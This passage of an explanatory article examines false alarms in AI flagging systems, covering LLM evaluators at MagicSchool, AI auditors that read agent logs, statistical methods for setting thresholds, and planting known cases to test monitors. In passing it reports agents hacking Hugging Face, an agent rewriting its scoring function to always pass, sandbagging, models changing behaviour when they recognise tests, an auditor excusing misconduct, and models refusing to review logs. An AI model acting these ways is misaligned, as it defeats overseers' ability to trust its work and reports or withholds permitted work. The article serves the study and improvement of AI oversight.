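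Agarwal also describes the opposite error. His agents unanimously rejected a real flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, on the grounds that an attacker would need a file of at least 174 megabytes to trigger it. He assigned another agent to look for a smaller file, and it found a way to trigger the flaw with 4.8 kilobytes.

Agarwal concludes that unanimity should not raise confidence by itself, which goes too far as a general rule. When Kohli's nine judges all agreed, they were right more often than the best single judge was overall, so their agreement was evidence, though much weaker than it looked. Agarwal is still right to demand a test wherever one is possible. The test also needs checking, because one of his demonstrations of a leak in another library turned out to be detecting its own calculation.

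In his final method, agents try to disprove each candidate before anyone tests it. They rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates, but he did not measure how many of the rejected ones were real. He also developed the method as he went along, so it is hard to say which part worked.

### MagicSchool's 21 evaluators

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, such as lesson planners and chatbots for students. It uses LLM judges, which it calls evaluators, to look for faults in those tools' output. Each of the 21 evaluators checks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis, stating something false or stopping mid-sentence. Their flags go to analysts, who decide whether the product needs changing. Other systems handle urgent warnings about students.

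*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false flags came to fill most of the analysts' queue. In six months, the evaluators reported 140,000 failures, and a second LLM judge disagreed with 94% of them. The team then changed the evaluators and compared the old and new versions on 2,482 artificial test cases.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
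| Cases with at least one flag | 2,086 | 72 |
| True flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 49% |

The median old evaluator flagged only 1.9% of the cases. But under the OR rule, a case was listed if any of the 21 evaluators flagged it, and 84% of cases were. If the evaluators had flagged cases independently at the same individual rates, 87% would have been listed.

Two of the 21 evaluators were far worse than the rest. The one for shallow answers flagged 55% of cases and the one for typical AI phrasing flagged 44%, and together they produced about three-fifths of all flags. Removing them would not have been enough. None of the other 19 flagged more than about 15% of cases, but if they were independent, together they would still have flagged nearly half.

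Many of the evaluators contained a second OR rule, because their instructions included checklists and the judge could fail a response on any one item. The flattery evaluator's checklist had four items, including three or more phrases of praise close together. A response that praised a student's paragraph for good reasons and then corrected it could fail on that item alone. Each added item, even a sensible one, gave the judge another chance to misread a response.

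### Three changes and their limits

The team told the judge for 11 evaluators to consider the response as a whole instead of failing it on a single item. It also told some judges to pass anything debatable, or to fail a response only if the fault dominated it. For each evaluator, it chose the best of three models.

The third change was to run the judge several times on the same response. Sixteen evaluators now use panels of three to five runs, and a response fails only if every run fails it. This AND rule takes little extra compute because the panel stops as soon as one run passes the response. It works well against random errors. If a judge wrongly fails a response 30% of the time, five independent runs will all fail it only about 0.2% of the time. But repeated runs don't help when the judge makes the same mistake every time. The evaluator for incomplete answers used five runs, and all 20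 of its remaining flags were false.

Rohlfs and colleagues did not test the three changes separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The team chose the new settings using the same 2,482 cases it used to measure precision, so the evaluators would probably do worse on new cases. It also checked the old flags partly by fixed rules and the new ones entirely by hand. This difference can hardly explain the improvement, since even twice as many true flags before the changes would have meant a precision of only 1.2%. But of the 43 true flags after the changes, 30 concerned responses that were malformed or cut off, which are among the easiest faults to confirm.

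The team wrote 570 examples of obvious, serious failures to check that the stricter evaluators still caught them. The new versions caught all of them, while the old versions had missed a few. But the examples were artificial, and the team discarded borderline ones. Some evaluators were tested on as few as 12 examples, and a perfect score on 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%. Nobody knows how many moderate failures the new evaluators miss in real use. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this for a system that guides product changes, but say that a panel requiring unanimity would be wrong for front-line moderation.

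The changes did not fix five other evaluators, which had to check whether a response followed every instruction in a conversation. Their best versions still flagged between 2% and 21% of the test cases. A long conversation can contain many instructions, so the checklist grows with the input and the team can't shorten it in advance. The team now plans to write separate evaluators for the few instructions that matter most.

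MagicSchool also had a severe case of threshold drift. When a supplier upgraded the model behind the evaluator for factual accuracy, the share of responses flagged rose from 3% to 89% in one day. The team had to spend time confirming that the products had not suddenly started making false statements. A unanimous panel offers little protection against this because every run uses the same upgraded model.

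### AI auditors that read other agents' logs

AI agents leave logs of their reasoning and actions that can be far too long for people to read. METR had about 1,300 transcripts when it investigated how a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Some transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, and METR spent roughly $400,000 on having AI models analyse the evidence. It warned that these models might have made errors it had not caught, and that one of them often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. A reviewer with that habit would tend to excuse misconduct rather than raise false alarms.

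In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) measured such errors by repeating METR's monitoring test on its hand-labelled records, with newer models added. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the cheating and around 80% of the sandbagging. Every auditor caught one easy case, in which an agent had altered the function that scored its work so that it always passed, and had said so in its reasoning. Two recent models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs, though Hall and Thompson think a different prompt would have got them to do it.

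They also found that trying harder to catch every real problem produced more false alarms to sift through. This matters more when there are more logs. With METR's 1,300 transcripts, a 5% false-positive rate would produce at most 65 false alarms, which a small team could read. If a company audited 1,000,000 agent sessions a day, of which 1,000 involved sandbagging, the auditor would catch 800 of them but, at the same 5% rate, wrongly flag about 50,000 honest sessions, a precision of 1.6%.

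Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. MagicSchool can also tolerate a fair number of misses, because a few clear examples of a fault can be enough to correct the product that causes it. Someone guarding a system against sabotage cannot, because a single session that the auditor misses may do the damage.

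An estimate of how common a behaviour is can tolerate errors because it doesn't require knowing which flags are right. If *q* is the share of sessions that the auditor flags, and *s* and *f* are its sensitivity and false-positive rate, then the base rate is

*b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If an auditor has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and it flags 8% of sessions, the base rate is (8% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 4%. Three in five of its flags would be false.

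The calculation is unreliable when the behaviour is rare. If one session in a thousand involved sandbagging, the auditor would flag 5.075% of all sessions, almost all by mistake. An operator who believed the false-positive rate was 4.9% instead of 5% would then estimate the base rate at 0.23%, more than double the true rate. Few operators know their auditor's error rates that precisely, especially on logs that differ from the ones in the test.

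Changes over time are easier to measure, because a constant false-positive rate cancels out. If the flagged share rises from 8% to 11%, the behaviour has become four percentage points more common, even if the operator's estimate of the false-positive rate is slightly wrong. This holds only while the auditor stays the same, because an upgrade like the one at MagicSchool would look like a sudden rise in misconduct.

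## How to test an AI agent for this behaviour and limit it

Before an operator connects a new source to an AI agent, a controlled test can show whether the source makes the agent sharper or only makes it flag more. The steps are:

1. Collect true cases and clean cases, and keep some of each aside for setting thresholds.
2. Fix the model version, the prompt, the tools and the settings.
3. Run the agent on every case without the new source, with a placebo source of the same length and format, and with the new source. If there are several new sources, add them one at a time.
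4. Repeat every run several times.
5. Count the true cases caught and the clean cases flagged.
6. Adjust the thresholds until every version flags the same number of clean cases, and compare their catches. Then compare what each version catches within the review budget.
7. Convert the results to the base rate that the agent will meet in use.

Only the source should differ between runs. Kumar and colleagues kept their prompts identical except for the block of text that held the source. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark for AI code reviewers, also keeps the software around the model constant, because small changes to it can alter an agent's behaviour. If an LLM judge scores the agent's output, the same judge has to score every version, since *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) found that judges differ in strictness.

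The placebo shows how many extra flags come just from giving the agent more to read, as happened when Kumar and colleagues gave their judge a mismatched document. A good placebo for a bank would be another customer's records. Irrelevant material can also make an agent's own work less accurate. Two models tested by Kumar and colleagues answered 32% and 45% of questions correctly without any supporting text, but both answered only 20% correctly when given text that belonged to a different question.

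The test needs clean cases because an agent that flags everything gets a perfect score on faulty cases alone. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes models that reject correct code because they infer requirements nobody stated or speculate about crashes without evidence. The clean set should include cases that look suspicious, in about the same proportion as in actual use.

However, a case with no known fault may still have one. *PROBE* (2026) had coding agents search whole projects for bugs and compared their findings with the bugs their maintainers had fixed. The best of ten models found 20.8% of those bugs, and stronger models or more reasoning mostly produced more findings, not better ones. But a panel of LLM judges confirmed that most of the findings were real bugs of other kinds. Someone should therefore check a sample of the flags on supposedly clean cases by hand, ideally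 without knowing which version of the agent raised them.

An agent that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust. The operator can ask it for a score instead, or run it several times on each case and use the share of runs that flag the case. With an open model, the operator can also use the probability the model gives to each verdict. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small judge model.

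### A worked example

Suppose the test set has 50 true cases and 1,000 clean ones. With its existing sources, the agent catches 30 true cases and flags 20 clean ones. With a new source added, it catches 38 true cases and flags 60 clean ones. The new source adds eight catches and 40 false flags, or five false flags for each extra catch. Many operators would accept that ratio.

But one in 21 cases in the test set is true. If only one in 1,000 is true in actual use, every 100,000 cases contain 100 true ones and 99,900 clean ones. The last two rows of the table show two possible results after the operator raises the threshold until the agent again flags only 20 clean cases.

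| Version | Caught (of 50) | Clean cases flagged (of 1,000) | True flags per 100,000 cases | False flags per 100,000 cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing sources | 30 | 20 | 60 | 1,998 | 2.9% |
| New source, same threshold | 38 | 60 | 76 | 5,994 | 1.3% |
| New source, threshold reset: sharper | 34 | 20 | 68 | 1,998 | 3.3% |
| New source, threshold reset: only looser | 30 | 20 | 60 | 1,998 | 2.9% |

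At the old threshold, the source adds 16 true flags and about 4,000 false ones for every 100,000 cases, or about 250 false flags for each extra true one. The agent still passes Axelsson's minimum test, because adding random cases to the list until it held 60 clean ones would have caught only about 31 true cases. But the old version might also have caught 38 if the operator had lowered its threshold.

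Resetting the agent's threshold so that it again makes 20 false flags shows whether the source has made it more accurate at that threshold. If it now catches 34 true cases instead of 30, it has become more accurate. If it still catches 30, the source has only made it flag more readily. A source can help at one threshold and not at another, so it is also worth lowering the old version's threshold until it makes 60 false flags and checking whether it catches 38 true cases, as the new version does. If the placebo alone raises the false flags from 20 to 50, most of the increase comes from the extra text rather than from what the source contains.

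When true cases are this rare, nearly all flags are false, so versions with the same false-positive rate flag almost the same number of cases. The comparison above is therefore the right one for a team that can review about 2,000 flags per 100,000 cases.

Some review budgets are far smaller. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week, and that people read about 50 of them after other AI systems have filtered and summarised the flags. A data source that doubled the flags would matter to those readers only if it changed which 50 they saw, so a test would have to compare the very top of the ranking. That takes a large test set. If reviewers can open 50 flags per 100,000 cases, at most one clean case in 2,000 can reach them, and 1,000 clean cases are too few to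 measure such a low rate.

### How much a small test can show

The extra catches in the example might be due to chance. Both versions were run on the same cases, so only the cases on which they disagree help compare them. Suppose the new version, at the old threshold, caught ten cases that the old version missed, and missed two that the old version caught. If adding the source made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This is McNemar's test, which Kumar and colleagues also used.

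After the reset, the gain is only four cases. If the new version gained six and lost two, chance alone would produce a split this uneven 29% of the time, so 34 catches would be encouraging but far from proof. With 200 true cases and the same proportions, that figure would fall below 1%. The rise from 20 to 60 false flags is too large to be chance, however the flags overlap. A test of this size can therefore show that an agent flags more readily much more easily than it can show that the agent flags more accurately. The estimate of 250 false flags per extra hit is also rough, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 140 to 1,200.

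Repeating a test shows how much of a difference in results comes from the model's randomness. Kumar and colleagues twice repeated their tests with reference summaries, and balanced accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Results probably vary more for agents that take many steps.

However, repeating a run doesn't add new cases. Gan and colleagues studied judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed its task, and found that attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. One of their datasets had 520 attempts at 13 tasks, which contained about as much information as 30 independent attempts. Kohli used the same calculation for effective votes. If an operator runs an agent four times on each of 50 cases and results on the same case have a correlation of 0.8, the 200 results contain about as much information as 59 independent ones.

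Ignoring this can make a system look safer than it is. On another dataset, with 512 attempts at 32 tasks, a standard statistical method indicated that a judge could decide 98% of the attempts alone with an error rate of at most 20%. The method is supposed to be wrong at most 5% of the time. But when Gan and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples of whole tasks from the data, the error rate exceeded 20% in 17.5% of the samples. They recommend estimating uncertainty from such samples. They could not make the standard method fail in simulations, though, so the problem may be limited to datasets with few tasks and many attempts at each.

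An agent that flags no clean cases in a test can still have a false-positive rate above zero. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of no flags in *n* independent clean cases is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for *f* of about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

Zero flags in 3,000 clean cases therefore means the false-positive rate is probably below 0.1%. At a base rate of one in 1,000, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would still produce 100 false flags per 100,000 cases, more than the 60 true flags in the example. To show that such an agent's precision was above 90%, the operator would need about 45,000 clean cases with no flags.

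*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, also applies the rule to subgroups. If 300 of the 3,000 clean cases come from new customers, the test only shows that the false-flag rate for new customers is below about 1%. The rule also applies to misses, so an agent that catches all 50 true cases in the test may still miss up to 6% of true cases in use.

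The rule can change a result drastically. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* reports a search for pieces of RNA that occur in liver tumours but not in healthy tissue. When the 3/*n* limit was applied, the number of candidates with proper support for being absent from healthy tissue fell from 981 to 8.

### Five limits and what they cost

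The operator can reset the threshold after every change of source, as in the example. This loses some catches, four of the 38 in that case, and requires labelled cases each time. The operator should choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure the results on another. MagicSchool used the same cases for both, so its results may look too good. Reusing a test set many times also makes results look too good, but more gradually.

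A fixed review budget limits the time reviewers spend. However, the list stays the same length when true cases become more common, so some of them may not fit. In a month with few true cases, the list fills with weak ones unless the operator also sets a minimum score.

A budget is also useful when another program acts on the flags. Kumar and colleagues had a judge review AI-written responses without seeing the instructions the responses were supposed to follow. The model that wrote the responses then revised them. After one round, the share of requirements met had fallen from 84% to 70%, because the revisions fixed 90 faults but broke 331 things that had been right. Telling the model to revise without a report from the judge raised the share to 87%. In a smaller run, acting only on the judge's most serious complaint still lowered the share, but by 3.8 percentage points instead of 10.1.

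Independent confirmation means that a flag counts only if a separate check agrees. This AND rule misses some true cases, but it can use few resources because only flagged cases need the second check. Böttcher and Felder show that the order of two tests affects the resources needed but not which cases pass both. It is usually best to start with a test that uses few resources and flags few cases.

If an independent check passed 90% of true flags and 10% of false ones, it would cut the longest list in the example to about 68 true flags and 600 false ones per 100,000 cases, a precision of 10%. A loose threshold can therefore be a good first stage. But if the check repeated the agent's mistake on half of the false flags, about 3,300 false flags would get through instead of 600.

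*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested a second stage of this kind in a company, using language models to sort the warnings from conventional bug scanners. The best method classified 93% to 94% of the warnings correctly. It was less accurate when a warning depended on several functions, and it could not find bugs the scanners had missed. Agarwal gives reviewers different information and adds a critic built on another model, so that they are less likely to make the same errors. He still runs the code at the end, because the reviewers can be wrong even when they all agree.

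Requiring the agent to cite evidence for every flag takes fewer resources. Kumar and colleagues found that it can reduce false complaints while losing hardly any true ones. A program can also check that the quoted text exists. However, an agent can't quote a missing line, so the rule works better for contradictions than for omissions. The rule can also discard true alarms that come with bad reasons, such as those from Kezendirane's small monitor.

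The operator can also say in the prompt that "no problems found" is a complete answer, because an agent told to find the problems in a file may treat an empty report as a failure. In one test, Kumar and colleagues made a related change by asking the judge whether a response met every requirement, instead of whether it was good. The share of satisfied requirements that it wrongly flagged fell from 55% to about 41%, but the revised responses did not get measurably better. An agent may also report no problems to avoid work, and the operator can detect this only by testing it on true cases.

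### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

A threshold on the score controls the false-positive rate, but reviewers often care more about the share of flagged cases that are false. The *false discovery rate* is the expected value of that share. It equals one minus the average precision, except that an empty list counts as having no errors. Benjamini and Hochberg published the standard procedure for controlling it in 1995.

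The procedure needs each case's *p-value*, the probability that a clean case would score at least as high. The operator can estimate it from clean cases. If nine of 1,000 clean cases score higher than the new one, its p-value is about 1%. To keep the false discovery rate among *m* cases at or below a chosen level *q*, the operator sorts the p-values from lowest to highest. She then finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most *qk*/*m* and flags the first *k* cases.

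Suppose there are ten cases and *q* is 10%. The five lowest p-values are:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | No |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.210 | 0.05 | No |

If the other five p-values are all higher than 0.21, the fourth p-value is the last one within its limit. The operator therefore flags the first four cases, including the third, even though its p-value exceeds its own limit.

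A fixed cutoff of 5% would flag the same four cases. But if those four came from a search of 100 cases, each limit would be a tenth as large, and the procedure would flag none of them unless many other cases also had very low p-values. The fixed cutoff would still flag all four, and probably about five innocent cases too. Unlike the rule in the hotel example, the procedure requires stronger evidence as the search grows.

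The guarantee requires the clean cases to be like the innocent cases the agent encounters in use. The cases must also be independent, or related only in certain ways. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (Zhu and Simeone, 2026) points out that a version based on *e-values*, another measure of evidence, works regardless of how the cases are related.

The clean set must also be very large when true cases are rare. With 1,000 clean cases, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.001. In a search of 100,000 cases with *q* at 50%, the procedure can flag cases with that p-value only if there are at least 200 of them. An agent that scored all 100 true cases above every case in the clean set would barely reach 200, and only because about 100 innocent cases would also score that high by chance.

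### Conformal selection

Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, combined this procedure with the predictions of any model, a method now known as *conformal selection*. The operator needs a set of calibration cases, both true and innocent, that the model has not trained on. In the simplest version for yes-or-no questions, with *n* calibration cases, the p-value of a new case is

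*p* = (1 + number of innocent calibration cases with a higher score) / (*n* + 1)

The operator then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to these p-values. In effect, she uses the calibration cases to estimate how many false flags each threshold would produce, then picks the lowest threshold at which the estimated false flags make up no more than the chosen share of the list. Suppose there are 10,000 calibration cases and 10,000 new ones. If 19 innocent calibration cases and 100 new cases score above some threshold, about 20 of those 100 are probably innocent, so the threshold just meets a limit of 20% but not one of 10%.

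Jin and Candès tried the method on a set of 41,127 chemical compounds, about 3% of which were active against HIV. In each of 100 random splits of the data, about 8,000 compounds served as new cases. The averages were:

| Limit on the false discovery rate | Compounds selected | Share that were false | Share of active compounds found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26.5 | 9.6% | 8% |
| 20% | 64 | 19.6% | 17% |
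| 50% | 240 | 49.5% | 41% |

The method stayed within its limits, but the strict lists contained few of the active compounds. Jin and Candès used a small, briefly trained network, so a better model might have found more.

They also picked every compound that a standard method declared active with 90% confidence. About 80% of those picks were false, and even at 99% confidence more than 35% were. The 90% figure was correct on average over all compounds, but not for the few that the method selected.

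Conformal selection suits a system that keeps gaining sources. After each addition, the operator rescores the calibration cases with the new source and gets a new threshold, so the limit on false flags holds whether or not the source is useful. A useful source will tend to lengthen the list of flagged cases, while a useless one will leave it about the same or shorten it. If no case is likely enough to be true, the right output may be an empty list. The method can also limit the share of true cases among those that a system dismisses without review.

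The most demanding assumption is that the calibration cases and the new ones are *exchangeable*, which roughly means that only chance decided which case ended up in which group. Jin and Candès warn that last year's job applicants may have been stronger than this year's. A bank has a worse problem, because most of the payments it knows the truth about are ones it has already flagged and investigated. To get a fair calibration set, it would have to investigate a random sample of payments, most of them obviously legitimate. Fraudsters can also change their methods after the bank has calibrated its system.

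The guarantee is an average over many lists, so any single list can be worse. In the original method, the operator has to choose the limit before seeing the data. Zhu and Simeone let the operator choose the length of the list after seeing the data, and they provide an estimate of the share of the list that is false. The ratio of the actual false share to the estimated one is at most one on average. This would suit a team that can review only a fixed number of cases, since it could take the top 50 and learn roughly how many to expect to be wrong. *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (2025) extends the method to cases that come in groups, such as payments by the same customer.

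### Weighing misses against false alarms

These methods can't determine how many false flags a catch is worth. Decision-curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced for medical tests in 2006, requires the operator to state this. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. She should recommend a biopsy when the risk is above 10%, which is her *threshold probability*. The odds at that point are 1 to 9, so she regards missing a cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

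With base rate *b*, sensitivity *s*, false-positive rate *f* and odds *w* at the threshold probability, the *net benefit* of a test is

net benefit = *bs* − (1 − *b*)*fw*

In the example, 10% of the men have a dangerous cancer, and a test catches 40% of those cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. For this doctor, the net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09/9, or 0.03. The test is worth as much to her as finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Giving every man a biopsy has a net benefit of 0.10 − 0.90/9, or zero, so she should use the test.

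A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities, since people differ in how they weigh missed cases against false alarms. *Circulating Thioredoxin 1 as an Adjunct to Mammography for Breast Cancer Detection* used this method to evaluate adding a blood test to mammography, with thresholds from 1% to 30%. That range covers anyone who thinks missing a cancer is between about 2 and 99 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up.

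For the agent in the worked example, the net benefit per 100,000 cases, measured in catches, is:

| One miss is as bad as | Existing sources | New source, same threshold | New source, reset, 34 caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 false alarms | 20 | −44 | 28 |
| 250 false alarms | 52 | 52 | 60 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 58 | 70 | 66 |

If the threshold stays the same, adding the source is better than leaving it out only when a miss is more than 250 times as bad as a false alarm. Once the source is added, keeping the old threshold is better than resetting it only when a miss is more than 500 times as bad. For a bank, missing a very large fraud might be that bad, but missing a stolen card payment hardly would be.

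The source may also be expensive or intrusive to use. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many people one would test to find one true case if the test were perfect. Suppose the operator would look up at most 10,000 cases in the new source to make one catch. Looking up 100,000 cases is then worthwhile only if it adds at least ten catches. The sharper version adds only eight, so the operator should do without the source.

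Vickers and colleagues recommend choosing the option with the highest net benefit even if the difference is not statistically significant, just as a traveller would take the bus that has been faster on average. The margin of error may still matter to someone deciding whether to collect more data first, and *Decision curve analysis* covers confidence intervals and significance tests for net benefit. If the operator uses probabilities to decide which cases to flag, the net benefit calculation also needs those probabilities to be calibrated.

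A bigger weakness for this purpose is that the formula gives every false alarm the same weight. The first false flag of the day takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Once the list is longer than reviewers have time to check, each additional false flag may also keep a true case from being reviewed.

### Testing the reviewers and the system together

As with the bank's ten sources, reviewers can confirm fewer true cases when the list of flags is longer. If they open 2,000 randomly chosen flags per 100,000 cases and confirm 90% of the true cases among them, they will confirm about 52 true cases with the agent's existing sources, but only about 23 with the new source and the old threshold. A test of the agent alone would have shown that its sensitivity improved.

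An operator can measure the combined result by secretly inserting cases with known answers into normal work. Airports have long done this with baggage screeners. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of real luggage. Screeners learn at once whether they caught the threat. They seldom get this feedback otherwise, because real threats are rare. Screeners also see threats more often, which should counteract the tendency to miss rare targets. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

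At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the inserted threats. They may catch a smaller share of real threats, because some of the inserted images look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images. After adjusting for how they had picked the images, they found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray and 8% when it had used a bag. Screeners who learn to spot the flaws could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

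Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar measure for AI companies, the share of deliberately planted flaws that AI monitors and human reviewers together miss. Such tests are needed because people often assume, without checking, that human review works. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated safeguard in its field. It found only one directly relevant study, a very small one in which experts judged fabricated threat reports to be genuine as often as real ones.

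The operator should add the planted cases at the start of the process to see whether the agent failed to flag a case, the reviewers never opened it, or they opened it and dismissed it, since each failure has a different remedy. Planted clean cases are just as important, because they show how often the agent wrongly flags a case and the reviewer agrees. They have to be cases the agent tends to flag, or few will reach a reviewer. The operator also needs a reliable way to withdraw every planted case before anyone freezes an account or calls the police.

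Realistic tests are harder to build when the monitored system is also an AI agent. Pistillo and colleagues note that models are getting better at recognising tests and changing their behaviour in response. Planting a finished record of misconduct among the real ones avoids part of this problem, because the monitored agent never sees it, but the monitor might still recognise the record as artificial. The rule of three also applies here: if the monitor and the reviewers together catch all of 100 planted cases, they may still be missing up to 3% of similar cases, and possibly a much larger share of the kinds nobody thought to plant.
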